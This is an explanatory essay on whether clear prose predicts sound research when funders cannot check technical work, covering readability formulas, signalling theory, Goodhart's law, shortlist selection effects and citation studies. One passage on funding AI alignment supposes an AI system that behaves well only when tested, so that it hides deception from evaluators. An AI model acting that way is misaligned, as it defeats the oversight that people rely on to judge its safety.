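# Does Clear Writing Predict Research Quality When Funders Cannot Check the Technical Work?

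## What would it mean for clear writing to predict good research?

The people who decide which research to fund often cannot assess the technical work themselves. A foundation officer with a law degree, for example, may have to choose between two immunology proposals. Non-expert funders tend to fall back on the writing, which any educated person can judge. This is sensible only if the writing is a signal, meaning an observable feature that should change a reader's estimate of something the reader cannot see.

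The question sounds simpler than it is, because "good writing" covers several different things and so does "good research".

### The funder's problem

John Wentworth, a data scientist turned AI researcher, described the funder's difficulty in *What Money Cannot Buy* and its sequel, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020). His central example is King Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people of his time, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a milder related disease. The king could have paid almost any price for that knowledge, but thousands of healers were promising protection, and he had no way to tell which one was right.

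Catching liars would not have helped much, since many people who are wrong sincerely believe what they claim. A bigger reward would not have helped much either, because it mostly attracts more claimants. Wentworth concludes that when non-experts cannot tell expertise from noise, "money cannot buy expertise", and that people who want results have to understand things for themselves.

In fact, Paris physicians had been quarrelling for years over inoculation, an older and riskier practice that used material from smallpox itself. Hektoen International (2021), a medical humanities journal, describes a bitter debate inside the Faculty of Medicine, with Joseph de l'Epine leading the opponents and Antoine Petit the supporters, until the Faculty settled on a sort of half-toleration in 1768. Louis therefore did not need to discover an obscure farmer, because doctors with excellent credentials were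 already recommending a protection that worked, though equally credentialed colleagues opposed it. The philosophes, the writers of the French Enlightenment, also campaigned for inoculation in letters, publications and speeches. They wrote some of the best prose in France and were right about inoculation, so a king who simply trusted eloquent writers might have lived longer. But one case can't show that eloquent writers are usually right.

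Wentworth's conclusion is also conditional. A commenter on the sequel observed that recognising an expert is itself a form of expertise, and people surely have it to different degrees. A funder who picks slightly better than chance gets slightly more for the money. In practice, it matters how much each available clue improves a funder's choices, and prose is the easiest clue to check.

AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, is harder for an outside funder to check than a vaccine trial, which ends with a count of who fell ill. Suppose a team reports a method for detecting when an AI system is deceiving its user. To check this, someone has to get access to the system, rerun the method, and find cases where they know independently whether the system was deceiving anyone. Good behaviour during testing is weak evidence, because a system that behaves well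 only when tested looks the same from outside. The claim funders care about most is usually about later, more capable systems, which nobody can test yet.

Specialists also disagree about which lines of alignment work could succeed at all, so funders face the same problem the king had with his doctors. Another commenter on Wentworth's sequel thought that people trying to reduce AI risk had more money than knowledge, and reported that in cost-benefit estimates a new consideration would often change a plan from helpful to harmful. That is one person's experience, but if it is typical, a funder can end up paying for work that does harm.

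### What "well written" and "good" can mean

A reader who calls a proposal well written might mean any of three things. A readability score is a number that a program computes from the lengths of sentences and words. Explanatory clarity is how well a text lets a reader see what the researchers claim, what they did, and how their work supports their claims. Persuasiveness is how much a text raises a reader's belief or enthusiasm, whether or not the evidence warrants it.

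Writing can be easy to read and persuasive without being informative. An invented abstract might read, "Our method makes AI safe. It works well. It is new." The words are short and might stir a hopeful donor, but they explain nothing. Another might read, "The detector flagged 31 of 50 deceptive answers it had not seen before, and wrongly flagged 9 of 50 honest ones." This is duller and harder to read, but a reader can now ask useful questions, such as who decided which answers were deceptive and whether nine false alarms are too many. This kind of clarity makes work checkable without making it correct, since the test answers might have been unusually easy to classify.

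Research quality can similarly mean several things. Soundness means that the methods and reasoning support the conclusions, so the result would survive competent checking. Perceived quality is the rating a reader or reviewer gives, which may be wrong. Citations (how often later papers refer to a paper) and funding decisions are easy to count but reflect many things besides soundness. Stephen (2024), in *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators*, draws on a framework that divides research quality into originality, plausibility and value. Soundness belongs under plausibility, so a paper can be sound without being useful. Stephen also notes that judges outside a field, including funding bodies, may rely on stand-ins such as citations and the journal's reputation.

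Researchers can easily measure one of these outcomes and name it after another. In *Assessing the Quality of Scientific Papers*, Vainshtein, Katz and colleagues (2017) collected almost 30,000 papers from highly ranked computer science conferences and recorded which pairs of words typically occur together in them, such as "source code" or "training set". They then scored other papers on their use of these pairs. Papers from three prestigious conferences scored well above papers from four obscure ones, and the researchers offered the score as an automated measure of overall quality. They had shown that papers at prestigious conferences share a vocabulary, but they had not tested whether any paper's conclusions were right.

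Three properties of prose and four outcomes make twelve possible relationships. Funders probably most need to know about the relationship between explanatory clarity and soundness. Researchers can most easily study the one between readability scores and citations, because a computer can collect both without anyone reading a paper.

### The Flesch formula

Rudolf Flesch, a campaigner for plain English, worked out the best-known readability score in the early 1940s:

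Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means the text is easier to read. A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − (1.015 × 20) − (84.6 × 1.5), or 59.6. A 100-word passage with 4 sentences and 180 syllables averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word, so it scores 206.835 − (1.015 × 25) − (84.6 × 1.8), or 29.2. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch sets the minimum for plain English at 60, which is about the level of the New York Daily News. He gives the Harvard Law Review a score of 32.

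Flesch reasoned, with some justification, that longer sentences take more mental work because a reader has to hold the ideas in mind until the sentence ends, and that long words also give the mind more to process. But longer words account for about 25 points of the 30-point gap between the two passages, and longer sentences for only about 5. Replacing a single one-syllable word with "interpretability", an ordinary seven-syllable term in AI research, lowers the score of a 100-word passage by about 5 points, as much as lengthening every sentence from 20 words to 25. Technical terms therefore lower a field's scores however well its members explain themselves.

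Word order doesn't affect a Flesch score. Flesch gives "John loves Mary" a score of 92, so "Mary loves John" must also score 92 despite reporting a different fact, as must the meaningless "loves Mary John". Shuffling the words of the first passage above, with the full stops left in place, doesn't change its 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables, so it still scores 59.6. In a 1999 debate that The Technical Editors' Eyrie Newsletter (2000) reported, the editor Geoff Hart suggested that buyers of such software scramble a sentence and ask for a refund if both versions get about the same rating. By Flesch's counting rules, the empty invented abstract scores 111, which is above the top of the scale, and the informative one scores 69.

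The formula also doesn't measure whether readers know a phrase. In UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), Caroline Jarrett and Ginny Redish point out that most formulas give "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights" the same score. Redish once helped revise a lease for low-income tenants and changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which every formula rated as easier. Tenants who struggled with reading read the new words faster, but were then alarmed because they knew what a security deposit was and had never heard of promise money.

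Readability formulas also do poorly in systematic tests. In *Are Readability Formulas Valid Tools for Assessing Survey Question Difficulty?*, Lenzner (2014) ran four formulas, including Flesch's, on 71 pairs of survey questions, each with a flawed version and an improved one. On average, the formulas identified the difficult version less than half the time, about as well as guessing would. This is a harsh test, because survey questions are very short and Flesch designed his formula for longer passages. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used whole paragraphs as well as sentences. They tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading newspaper articles, with each paragraph either in its original form or simplified by language teachers. They then tested how well scoring methods accounted for how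 much easier the simplified text was to read. Traditional formulas, commercial school systems and large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text that can write and assess prose) all did poorly. Simple properties of individual words did better, especially how unexpected a word is in its context.

So these readability scores are a weak guide even to how smoothly a text reads, and nobody designed them to detect whether its argument is coherent. They have a modest use as a warning. *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*, from the US government's healthcare quality agency (AHRQ), recommends rechecking the long words and sentences when a score is bad, but warns against using the score to judge the whole document.

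### What a correlation says

Most of the evidence on writing and research consists of correlations. The University of Hong Kong's *Correlation* tutorial defines two things as correlated if the presence of one makes the other more or less likely. Researchers usually express the strength of a correlation as a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the two measures rise together along a straight line, at −1 one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Squaring the number gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) cites a correlation of about 0.70 between readability formulas and schoolchildren's results on comprehension tests. Its square is 0.49, so about half of the variation remains unexplained.

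A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. Kincaid and colleagues tested 531 US Navy personnel, whose scores on the Navy's classification test averaged 54.7, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, around two-thirds of the personnel scored within one standard deviation of the average, or between about 47 and 63.

If clarity and soundness had a correlation of 0.3, a proposal one standard deviation clearer than average would be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations sounder than average. If clarity and soundness both follow bell curves, a funder that always backs the clearer of two proposals would pick the sounder one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a correlation of 0.1, the funder would pick the sounder one about 53 per cent of the time.

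Correlations also tend to be larger when the material is more varied, and this tends to inflate the results of readability research. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, describe a study in which features of texts explained 80 to 85 per cent of the variation in students' results, across texts of a very wide range of difficulty. When other researchers repeated it with seventh graders and texts suited to their grade, the figure fell to 20 to 40 per cent. The set of proposals a funder receives looks more like the seventh-grade sample. Most applicants have advanced degrees and have read the same application guidance, so any link between writing and soundness is probably weaker among their proposals than across writing in general.

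### Why one relationship says little about another

Even if readable papers attract more citations, and papers with more citations are better, it doesn't follow that readable papers are better. *Correlation Isn't Necessarily Transitive* (Giles, 2015) makes the general point, and a reader's comment there gives an example: the sum of two unrelated quantities correlates with each of them. Grant panel scores could work the same way. If they were the sum, in equal parts, of how well a proposal reads and how sound it is, they would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each, even if writing and soundness were unrelated.

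R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that, among three variables, two known correlations determine whether the third is positive or negative only if their squares add up to more than 1. Real figures in this area fall far short of that. Stephen reports that in a British national research assessment, citations had correlations with expert ratings of only 0.1 to 0.3 in the humanities and social sciences, and 0.3 to 0.5 in medicine, the life sciences and engineering. Even if citations had a correlation of 0.5 with both expert ratings and readability, the squares would add up to only 0.5, and the correlation between readability and expert ratings could lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Knowing that correlation still wouldn't establish a link between readability and soundness, because expert ratings measure perceived quality.

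### Prediction and causation

Clear writing predicts good research if well-written papers tend to be sound, and a funder can use that pattern without knowing its cause. The effect of editing a paper is a separate question. Editing can't repair a flawed experiment, but it may raise a reviewer's rating, which an experimenter can test by showing reviewers a rougher and a smoother version of the same work. Because the research in both versions is identical, this comparison can't show whether good writers do sounder work, however large the effect on ratings. Answering that requires comparing many different papers and establishing separately which of them are sound.

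Readability formulas show what happens when people mistake a predictor for a cause. Publishers saw that hard texts tend to have long sentences, and told editors to split the sentences up. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) gives an example from a school passage about a tree damaged by fire. In the original, the tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". An adapted version ended the sentence at "wounds" and began another, in which the tree grows new bark. This improves the readability score, but the reader now has to guess that the tree heals by growing the bark. UXmatters recounts an experiment in which Tom Duffy and Paula Kabance shortened a text's words and sentences, which lowered its reading level by as much as six school grades but did not help readers understand it better.

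Bruce and colleagues therefore held that a formula should be used only if the writer was not writing to satisfy it. The same condition applies to a funder who uses clear prose as a signal of good research. Clear writing might go with sound research when people write as they normally would. But once applicants know that the funder rewards clear writing, those with weak research have a strong reason to hire an editor.

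## Why might sound research be better written, and why might it not?

Clear writing isn't much use to a funder if a team with weak research can hire an editor and submit a proposal as clear as anyone else's. Whether an editor is enough depends on why sound research and clear writing would go together. People have offered several explanations, and some give more reason than others to expect the link to hold when weak teams hire editors.

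### Writing as a test of thinking

The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in *Economical Writing* (1985) that writing is part of the thinking. She thought people don't learn the details of an argument until they write them down, and that the details often reveal a flaw in the fundamentals. Many researchers instead treat writing as a chore that starts once the research is over.

Suppose researchers believe that a teaching programme helps weak readers. To write a clear sentence about how much it helps, they have to decide who counts as a weak reader and which test to use, and estimate what the children would have scored without the programme. If they never had a comparison group, they might not notice until they try to write that sentence.

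In *The Writing of Economics*, McCloskey (1987) compared content and expression to the yolk and white of a scrambled egg, which nobody can separate. This seems too strong, because editors routinely improve the writing in papers about experiments that ended months earlier.

Paul Graham (2025), an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, went further in *Good Writing*, arguing that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. While laying out a book, he rewrote sections that ran a line too long, and he always preferred the result. He thinks writers who have to change a passage won't accept a change that makes it less true, so the changes can only help. He also rereads parts of an essay 50 or 100 times, and finds mistakes easier to notice when the sentences flow.

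The bin comparison depends on the rewriter knowing and caring what is true. The editors who split up the school passage about the burned tree improved its readability score but lost the explanation of how the tree heals. Graham also relies mostly on his own experience. His one specific example is an annoying repeated phrase in a draft of the essay, which turned out to reflect a muddle in the ideas. A writer replying on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Good Writing*, found the claim plausible but asked for case studies and some idea of how large the effect is. The writer also wondered whether the time spent polishing sentences would improve the ideas more if spent on something else.

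Graham restricts the claim to writing that develops ideas. He accepts that when people run an experiment and then write a paper about it, the writing can be bad even though the ideas are good. This excludes much of the research that funders pay for, since rereading a paper won't reveal that a lab's samples were contaminated. The argument fits a philosophy paper much better. A grant proposal is somewhere in between, because applicants often work out a study's design by writing about it.

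Graham also accepts that a skilled liar can write something beautiful and false, so he weakens his claim to say that better-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent. His example is the false belief that a country has a fixed number of jobs. An essay built on that premise could consistently conclude that immigrants take other people's jobs.

He adds that consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest. But honest people can reason consistently from a false premise for a whole career. Rewriting helps them find contradictions within the text, but they can find out that the text is factually wrong only by checking its claims against evidence.

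The weaker claim that clear writing suggests understanding is easier to defend. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, treats clear exposition as a signal that writers understand their subject, though it allows that not everything can be summarised briefly. People who don't understand their own method usually struggle to explain it, so a good explanation is some evidence that they understand it. It is much weaker evidence that their data are good or their assumptions are true.

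### Clear claims are easier to attack

Clear writing also makes it easier for other people to find mistakes. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), an essay by a blogger who checks the claims in non-fiction books, calls a work legible if readers can easily see which claims its conclusions depend on and how to check them. The essay includes a made-up figure for England's GDP in 1700, along with a method and a set of tax records. The figure is almost certainly wrong, but it is easy to check, whereas a critic could check almost nothing in the statement "Historically, England was rich."

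The essay's example of clear but mistaken work is the psychologist Carol Dweck's *Mindset*, which describes an experiment on praising children for effort or for ability. Because Dweck reported the exact words the children heard, critics could object that the two groups' praise differed by only a few words, which seemed far too little to produce such large effects.

At the other extreme, the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization said early in the Covid pandemic that the virus wasn't airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. They gave no source for the 5-micron threshold. A researcher spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing it and concluded it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to travel deeper into the lungs than most infections.

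Vague writers therefore get some protection from criticism, because critics who want to answer a vague argument thoroughly have to imagine every reason someone might have for it, and many critics will give up. The essay calls this a tax on legibility, since clear writers attract the criticism that vague writers avoid. Researchers with weak work have more to lose from criticism, so they have more reason to be vague. If they do write more vaguely, clear papers will be sounder on average.

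Steven Pinker, in *Why Academics Stink at Writing* (2014), accepts that some academics hide behind obscure language, but he doubts that this explains much bad prose, because he knows many scholars who do groundbreaking work, have nothing to hide, and still write badly. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances, but even a fair number of such scholars would make bad prose a poor reason for rejecting anyone. Researchers can compare texts to test whether people with doubtful results write more obscurely.

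The argument also holds only if someone is likely to spot false claims. A hostile expert might read a published paper, but probably won't see a confidential application to a foundation with no technical staff. In that case a clear false claim is about as likely to go unnoticed as a vague one, so applicants with weak research risk little by writing clearly.

Readers can also easily overestimate how clear a text is. The blogger remembered James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states, as unusually easy to check because Scott had carefully labelled his sources, claims and conclusions. But when the blogger tried to check the date of the first walled state, it turned out that Scott hadn't defined "state" in the introduction or first three chapters. Some advertisements for alternative medicine exploit the same weakness by opening with precise, well-referenced numbers about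 neurons and then moving on to a treatment that has no stated connection with them. Such gaps are easy to miss when a text is pleasant to read, and often only someone trying to use the explanation will find them.

### Care as a general trait

Good researchers might also write well because they are careful people. McCloskey thought that faults of style signal incompetence and tend to occur together. In McCloskey's view, someone who doesn't know how to put parallel ideas in parallel form, and doesn't care, probably also summarises too much and is about as likely not to know how to think.

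McCloskey offers no data for this last step, but it isn't absurd. A team that leaves a table contradicting the text beside it may well have been careless with the data too. Such a table is a fault in how the research is reported, but a clumsy sentence might only mean that the team ran out of time. Paul Musgrave, in *Academics write well enough, actually*, points out that another round of revision is often not worthwhile for a scholar, who may lose a discovery to a rival by waiting. Careful people with limited time may sensibly concentrate on the experiment instead.

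McCloskey also insists that writing can be learned, and that anyone can learn to cut a quarter of the words in a first draft. This should worry funders, because people with weak research can learn it too.

### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* when something anyone can acquire still carries information. His example was education, but the argument applies to prose with little change.

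Spence imagines two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart before hiring, but can see how much education they have. Education doesn't make workers more productive in this example. Each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

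Less productive workers end up with 2 − y* if they meet the education requirement y* and 1 if they don't, so they won't meet it if y* is more than 1. More productive workers end up with 2 − y*/2 if they meet it, so they will if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If the requirement is 1.5, for example, meeting it would leave less productive workers with 0.5 instead of 1, and more productive workers with 1.25 instead of 1.

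If education costs both groups the same, they face the same choice, so either both get it or neither does, and the employer learns nothing from it. Everyone may still have to get it, however. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to those who meet the requirement and 1 to those who don't. Everyone will then meet a requirement of up to 0.5 units of education, because skipping it would lower their pay by at least as much as it saved them.

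Good writing works as a signal to funders only if it is harder or more expensive to produce for researchers with weak work than for those with sound work. Smooth sentences probably don't meet this condition, because researchers can hire an editor, who has no reason to charge more when the statistics are wrong. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors rework economics papers by PhD students, which took about six hours a paper.

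A checkable explanation is a more promising sign of sound research than readable prose. A team that chose its test cases properly only has to write down how it did so, while a team that didn't has to redo the work, admit the problem or invent an explanation, which is risky if anyone might check. A clear explanation can therefore satisfy Spence's condition even when readability doesn't, but much of the extra burden on weak teams comes from the risk of getting caught.

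Spence called the cost difference necessary but not sufficient for signaling. If workers in his example could get only one or three units of education, one unit wouldn't distinguish the better workers from the others, and three would cost the better workers too much. A funder can have the same problem if its application form has room for only a paragraph on method, because a sound team can't easily write a paragraph that a weak team couldn't match.

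Spence also noted that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless about another. Fluent prose, for example, might be good evidence that someone can write policy briefs but poor evidence that they can run a laboratory.

Spence's employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and revises any mistaken belief about education. But a typical non-expert funder can't judge the finished research, so they may go on mistakenly believing for decades that good prose indicates good research. This risk is especially high for funders of AI alignment research, because some of the research they fund makes claims about AI systems that don't exist yet.

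*Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence 1981), a later survey of these models, showed that education could look the same in the data whether it made people more productive or merely identified those who already were. Likewise, if clear writers do sounder research, it might be because writing improved their thinking or because good thinkers find writing easier. Making every applicant rewrite will improve the research only if writing itself helps.

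### Sound research in poor prose

Writing can also take more effort for reasons unrelated to the soundness of the research, most clearly when researchers work in a second language. *Science over language* (2024) reports that scientists from countries with low English proficiency take 51 per cent more time to write an article in English than native speakers do.

Journals seem to add to this disadvantage. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023) compared survey answers from researchers who had published one paper in English. Of those from countries with moderate English proficiency, 38.1 per cent said a journal had rejected their work because of the English, as did 35.9 per cent of those from countries with low proficiency and 14.4 per cent of native speakers. Over 42 per cent of each non-native group said journals often or always asked them to improve their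 English during revision, compared with 3.4 per cent of native speakers. These are the researchers' own accounts of why journals rejected or criticised their papers, and the survey didn't compare the soundness of the science.

Non-native English speakers don't seem to be less productive researchers. *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025) found that early and mid-career non-native speakers published more papers than native speakers when papers in other languages were counted. A funder would still need to know how sound those papers were, which a count doesn't measure.

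Spence's later model includes talented people who find the signal hard or expensive to acquire for reasons unrelated to their ability, and they can lose a great deal when employers rely on it. His earlier paper suggests a partial remedy. It distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't, and employers can interpret the same signal differently for people with different indices. First language works like an index, so a funder can reasonably expect less polish from someone writing in a third language but still expect them to explain where the data came from.

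Some research is also hard to write about in any language. McCloskey warned that making writing clearer often makes it less precise, and vice versa, and Graham thinks subtle ideas need longer and more complicated sentences. Removing every condition from a theorem, for example, makes it easier to read but probably false.

*Limits to Legibility*, a response to the essay on legible writing, takes this objection further. Its main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, and people can follow the sequence of positions it considered. But it uses a neural network to judge how promising a position is, and that judgement depends on an enormous number of past games in a way that nobody can easily spell out. *Limits to Legibility* argues that human experts work similarly. A grandmaster who had to play only the moves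 that were easiest to justify would play worse. People who have to justify a hunch may also invent a respectable argument that played no part in forming it.

The essay applies this to alignment research and suggests that some of the main disagreements there come down to judgement that experts can't yet put into words. A commenter replied that outsiders can check Go masters' expertise by their many wins, and that the masters have had many chances to learn from mistakes. Hunches about the safety of future AI systems have been tested far less. Another commenter answered that people can still look at past research and at who made good arguments early.

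The reply about Go masters is the stronger one from a funder's point of view. Unexplained judgement can be worth paying for, but a funder needs some reason to trust it, and difficult prose isn't one. This is compatible with the essay's advice that experts who rely on intuition should at least describe the experience behind it. They can do that clearly even if the intuition itself is hard to explain.

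### Weak research in good prose

Researchers with weak results also have a motive to persuade. A team whose drug doubled survival can just report the number, but a team whose drug had no measurable effect has to interest the reader in something else, such as an encouraging trend or the importance of the disease. That second team has a reason to be vague about its methods too. Weak results can therefore make writing both more persuasive and less clear, and a funder who counts both persuasiveness and clarity as "good writing" might not notice any difference from a paper with strong results.

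Persuasive writing can also help a true claim. Galileo's *Dialogo* convinced people that the Earth goes round the Sun, and McCloskey credits its superb Italian, since the book contained little new evidence. Galileo was right about the Earth's motion, but he was wrong to argue in the same book that this motion causes the tides, which he considered a powerful proof. The quality of the Italian wouldn't have helped a reader tell the good conclusion from the bad argument.

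Heimo Müller has been a funding applicant, evaluator and panel member for almost four decades. In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), Müller reports seeing brilliant researchers lose funding because they acknowledged uncertainty, and mediocre projects win it with detailed plans and concrete promises. If this is common, the most persuasive proposals may come from people who know less about what could go wrong, or are less willing to admit it.

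Applicants can also hire consultants to help write their proposals. Müller reports that some firms advertise a success rate of 65 per cent for one European funding scheme, about three times the average. This isn't good evidence of how much their writing helps, because the firms report the figure themselves and may turn away weak clients. It does show that there is a market for such help. Large language models now offer some of it at a much lower price.

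Müller treats this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern can break down when someone uses it to control people's behaviour.

Müller's essay is an insider's account without data, so it can't establish how far this has gone. Goodhart's law doesn't mean that every rewarded measure becomes useless. A funder that rewards short words will get them from everybody. If it instead rewards applicants for stating precisely what result would prove them wrong, and has someone check the answer, those with weak research will find the reward harder to get. Spence's cost condition suggests that the measures that hold up will be those that remain hard to fake after everyone knows about them.

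### What a modest link is worth

These mechanisms could all operate at once, so the useful question is how large their net effect is. The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for grant proposals.

Suppose writing quality and soundness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2. The best-written tenth of proposals would then average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean in soundness, but about 36 per cent of them would still be less sound than the average proposal. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-written tenth would average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 16 per cent of them would be below average.

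Funders often face a simpler choice between proposals that seem clear and proposals that don't. Suppose 30 per cent of proposals are sound, and that 60 per cent of the sound ones and 45 per cent of the unsound ones are clear. Out of 1,000 proposals, this gives:

| | Clear | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Unsound | 315 | 385 | 700 |
| Total | 495 | 505 | 1,000 |

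Of the 495 clear proposals, 180 are sound, so knowing that a proposal is clear raises the funder's estimate of the chance that it is sound from 30 per cent to 36 per cent. A funder that makes 100 grants at random among the clear proposals would back about six more sound projects than one that ignores the writing. The gain could easily justify a few hours of reading, but most of the money would still go to unsound work.

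The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a feature appears in sound work as in unsound work. Here it is 60 divided by 45, or 1.33. The ratio would have to be 2.33 for a clear proposal to be as likely sound as unsound. If 60 per cent of sound proposals were clear, for example, only about 26 per cent of unsound ones could be.

Graham thinks clumsy writing usually means the ideas are wrong too. In this example, 76 per cent of the unclear proposals are unsound, but so are 64 per cent of the clear ones, so he would be right mostly because unsound proposals are common. A funder that rejected every unclear proposal would lose 120 of the 300 sound ones.

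Rejecting unclear proposals could remove a larger share of sound work from applicants writing in a second language. Suppose half of applicants are second-language writers, and 30 per cent of proposals in each group are sound. Among native speakers, 70 per cent of sound proposals and 55 per cent of unsound ones are clear. Among second-language writers, the figures are 50 and 35 per cent. The totals in the table stay the same, but rejecting every unclear proposal would now remove half of the sound proposals from second-language writers and 30 per cent of those from native speakers. A clear proposal would also be slightly more likely to be sound if it came from a second-language writer (38 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for a native speaker).

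Clear writing can lose all its predictive value once applicants aim for it, an example of Goodhart's law. If applicants with unsound research hired enough editors to raise the share of their proposals that are clear from 45 to 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1. A clear proposal would then be sound 30 per cent of the time, the same as a proposal picked at random.

### How a shortlist can reverse the pattern

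A funder might notice that the worst-written proposals on its shortlist are the soundest and conclude that good writing is a sign of weak research. This can happen even when better-written proposals tend to be sounder among all applicants.

Suppose a first round shortlists every proposal in the table that is sound, clear or both. This removes 385 of the 1,000 proposals and leaves 615. All 120 unclear proposals on the shortlist are sound, because they could not have been shortlisted otherwise. Of the 495 clear ones, only 36 per cent are sound. The correlation between clarity and soundness is about 0.14 among all the applicants but about −0.5 on the shortlist.

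Nobody running a first round can identify every sound proposal, but the reversal doesn't depend on such a strict rule. Suppose a panel scores writing and soundness accurately, adds the two scores with equal weight and keeps the top fifth. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 between them among all applicants becomes about −0.5 among those kept, and even a correlation of 0.5 becomes about −0.2. This happens because a poorly written proposal needs a very high soundness score to get through, while a very well written one can get through with a lower score.

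How much credit a funder should give clear writing therefore depends on how the proposals were screened. In unscreened applications, it might deserve a little extra credit. If technical reviewers have already chosen the proposals partly for substance and partly for style, a clumsy one may have been chosen for its substance, and marking it down again for style would be a mistake. A first round that requires proposals to meet separate minimum standards for soundness and writing doesn't reverse the link between the two, although it does leave less variation for the funder to learn from.

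Journals also filter papers. If editors sometimes accept badly written papers because the research is excellent, or ordinary research because it is well written, the link between good writing and sound research will look weaker among published papers than among submitted manuscripts.

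## Are papers that are easier to read cited more or rated higher?

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from papers that had already been selected for publication. Many studies have compared such papers' readability scores with their citation counts, with conflicting results. Studies that span many fields mostly find that papers with harder-to-read abstracts are cited slightly more, while studies of economics and machine learning find that easier-to-read papers are cited more.

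### Readability and citations

The largest of these studies is *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers* (Sienkiewicz and Altmann, 2016). It covers 4.3 million papers published between 1995 and 2004 in more than 1,500 journals, and counts their citations up to the end of 2014. One of its measures is the Gunning fog index, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and more long words, so a higher score means a harder text. Among typical papers, those with harder abstracts tended to have more citations in 68 per cent of journals.

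In the other journals, nearly a third of the total, harder-to-read abstracts had no more citations than easier ones, or had fewer. Longer abstracts were associated with more citations in 97 per cent of journals, and having more authors was in more than 92 per cent. Sienkiewicz and Altmann call the effects weak, but by their definition a feature could be associated with 60 per cent more citations for each standard deviation and still count as weak.

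Smaller studies mostly agree on the direction of the relationship but not on its size. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) reviews several of them. Didegah and Thelwall studied about 16,000 papers in each of three areas. They found that papers with harder abstracts were cited more in biology and biochemistry, but found no link in chemistry or the social sciences. The rank correlation in biology and biochemistry, which compares the order of the papers on each measure rather than the raw numbers, was 0.073, so readability accounted for roughly 0.5% of the variation in rank. Gazni also found that papers with harder abstracts were cited more, but reported correlations of between 0.47 and 0.82 for papers from five American universities, far higher than in any other readability study in the review.

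Times Higher Education's *Need a citation?* reported Lennart Ante's finding that abstracts on emerging technologies get more citations when they are harder to read. Ante worried that this gives scientists an incentive to write less readably to look competent. Kousha and Thelwall's review mistakenly says he found that easier abstracts get more citations. This kind of mistake is easy to make because a higher Flesch score means a text is easier to read, while a higher fog index means it is harder.

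In economics, by contrast, two studies found that easier papers were cited more. Dowling, Hammami and Zreik (2018), in *Easy to read, easy to cite?*, studied 3,229 articles in Economics Letters and found that those with easier abstracts got more citations, especially in macroeconomics and in mathematical and quantitative methods. McCannon (2019), in *Readability and research impact*, scored the readability of introductions in the American Economic Review and found that papers with the hardest introductions got fewer citations.

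Results in machine learning, where many AI alignment researchers publish, resemble those in economics. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, analysed abstracts from 1987 to 2024 at NeurIPS, the field's flagship conference. They compared the most-cited tenth of each year's papers with the least-cited tenth on fifteen measures, and the most-cited papers' abstracts were easier to read on twelve.

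The gaps were tiny, however. The average Flesch score was 20.8 for the most-cited papers and 18.7 for the least-cited, with a standard deviation of about 12 points within each group, judging by the published margins of error. If the scores follow bell curves, a random abstract from the most-cited tenth would be easier to read than one from the least-cited tenth only about 55 per cent of the time. The comparison also leaves out the middle 80 per cent of papers, where the differences are presumably smaller still. Rangarajan and Krishnan use the result to support a proposal that NeurIPS should flag hard abstracts at submission. The prospect of more citations is a weak reason to do that, though there may be good ones.

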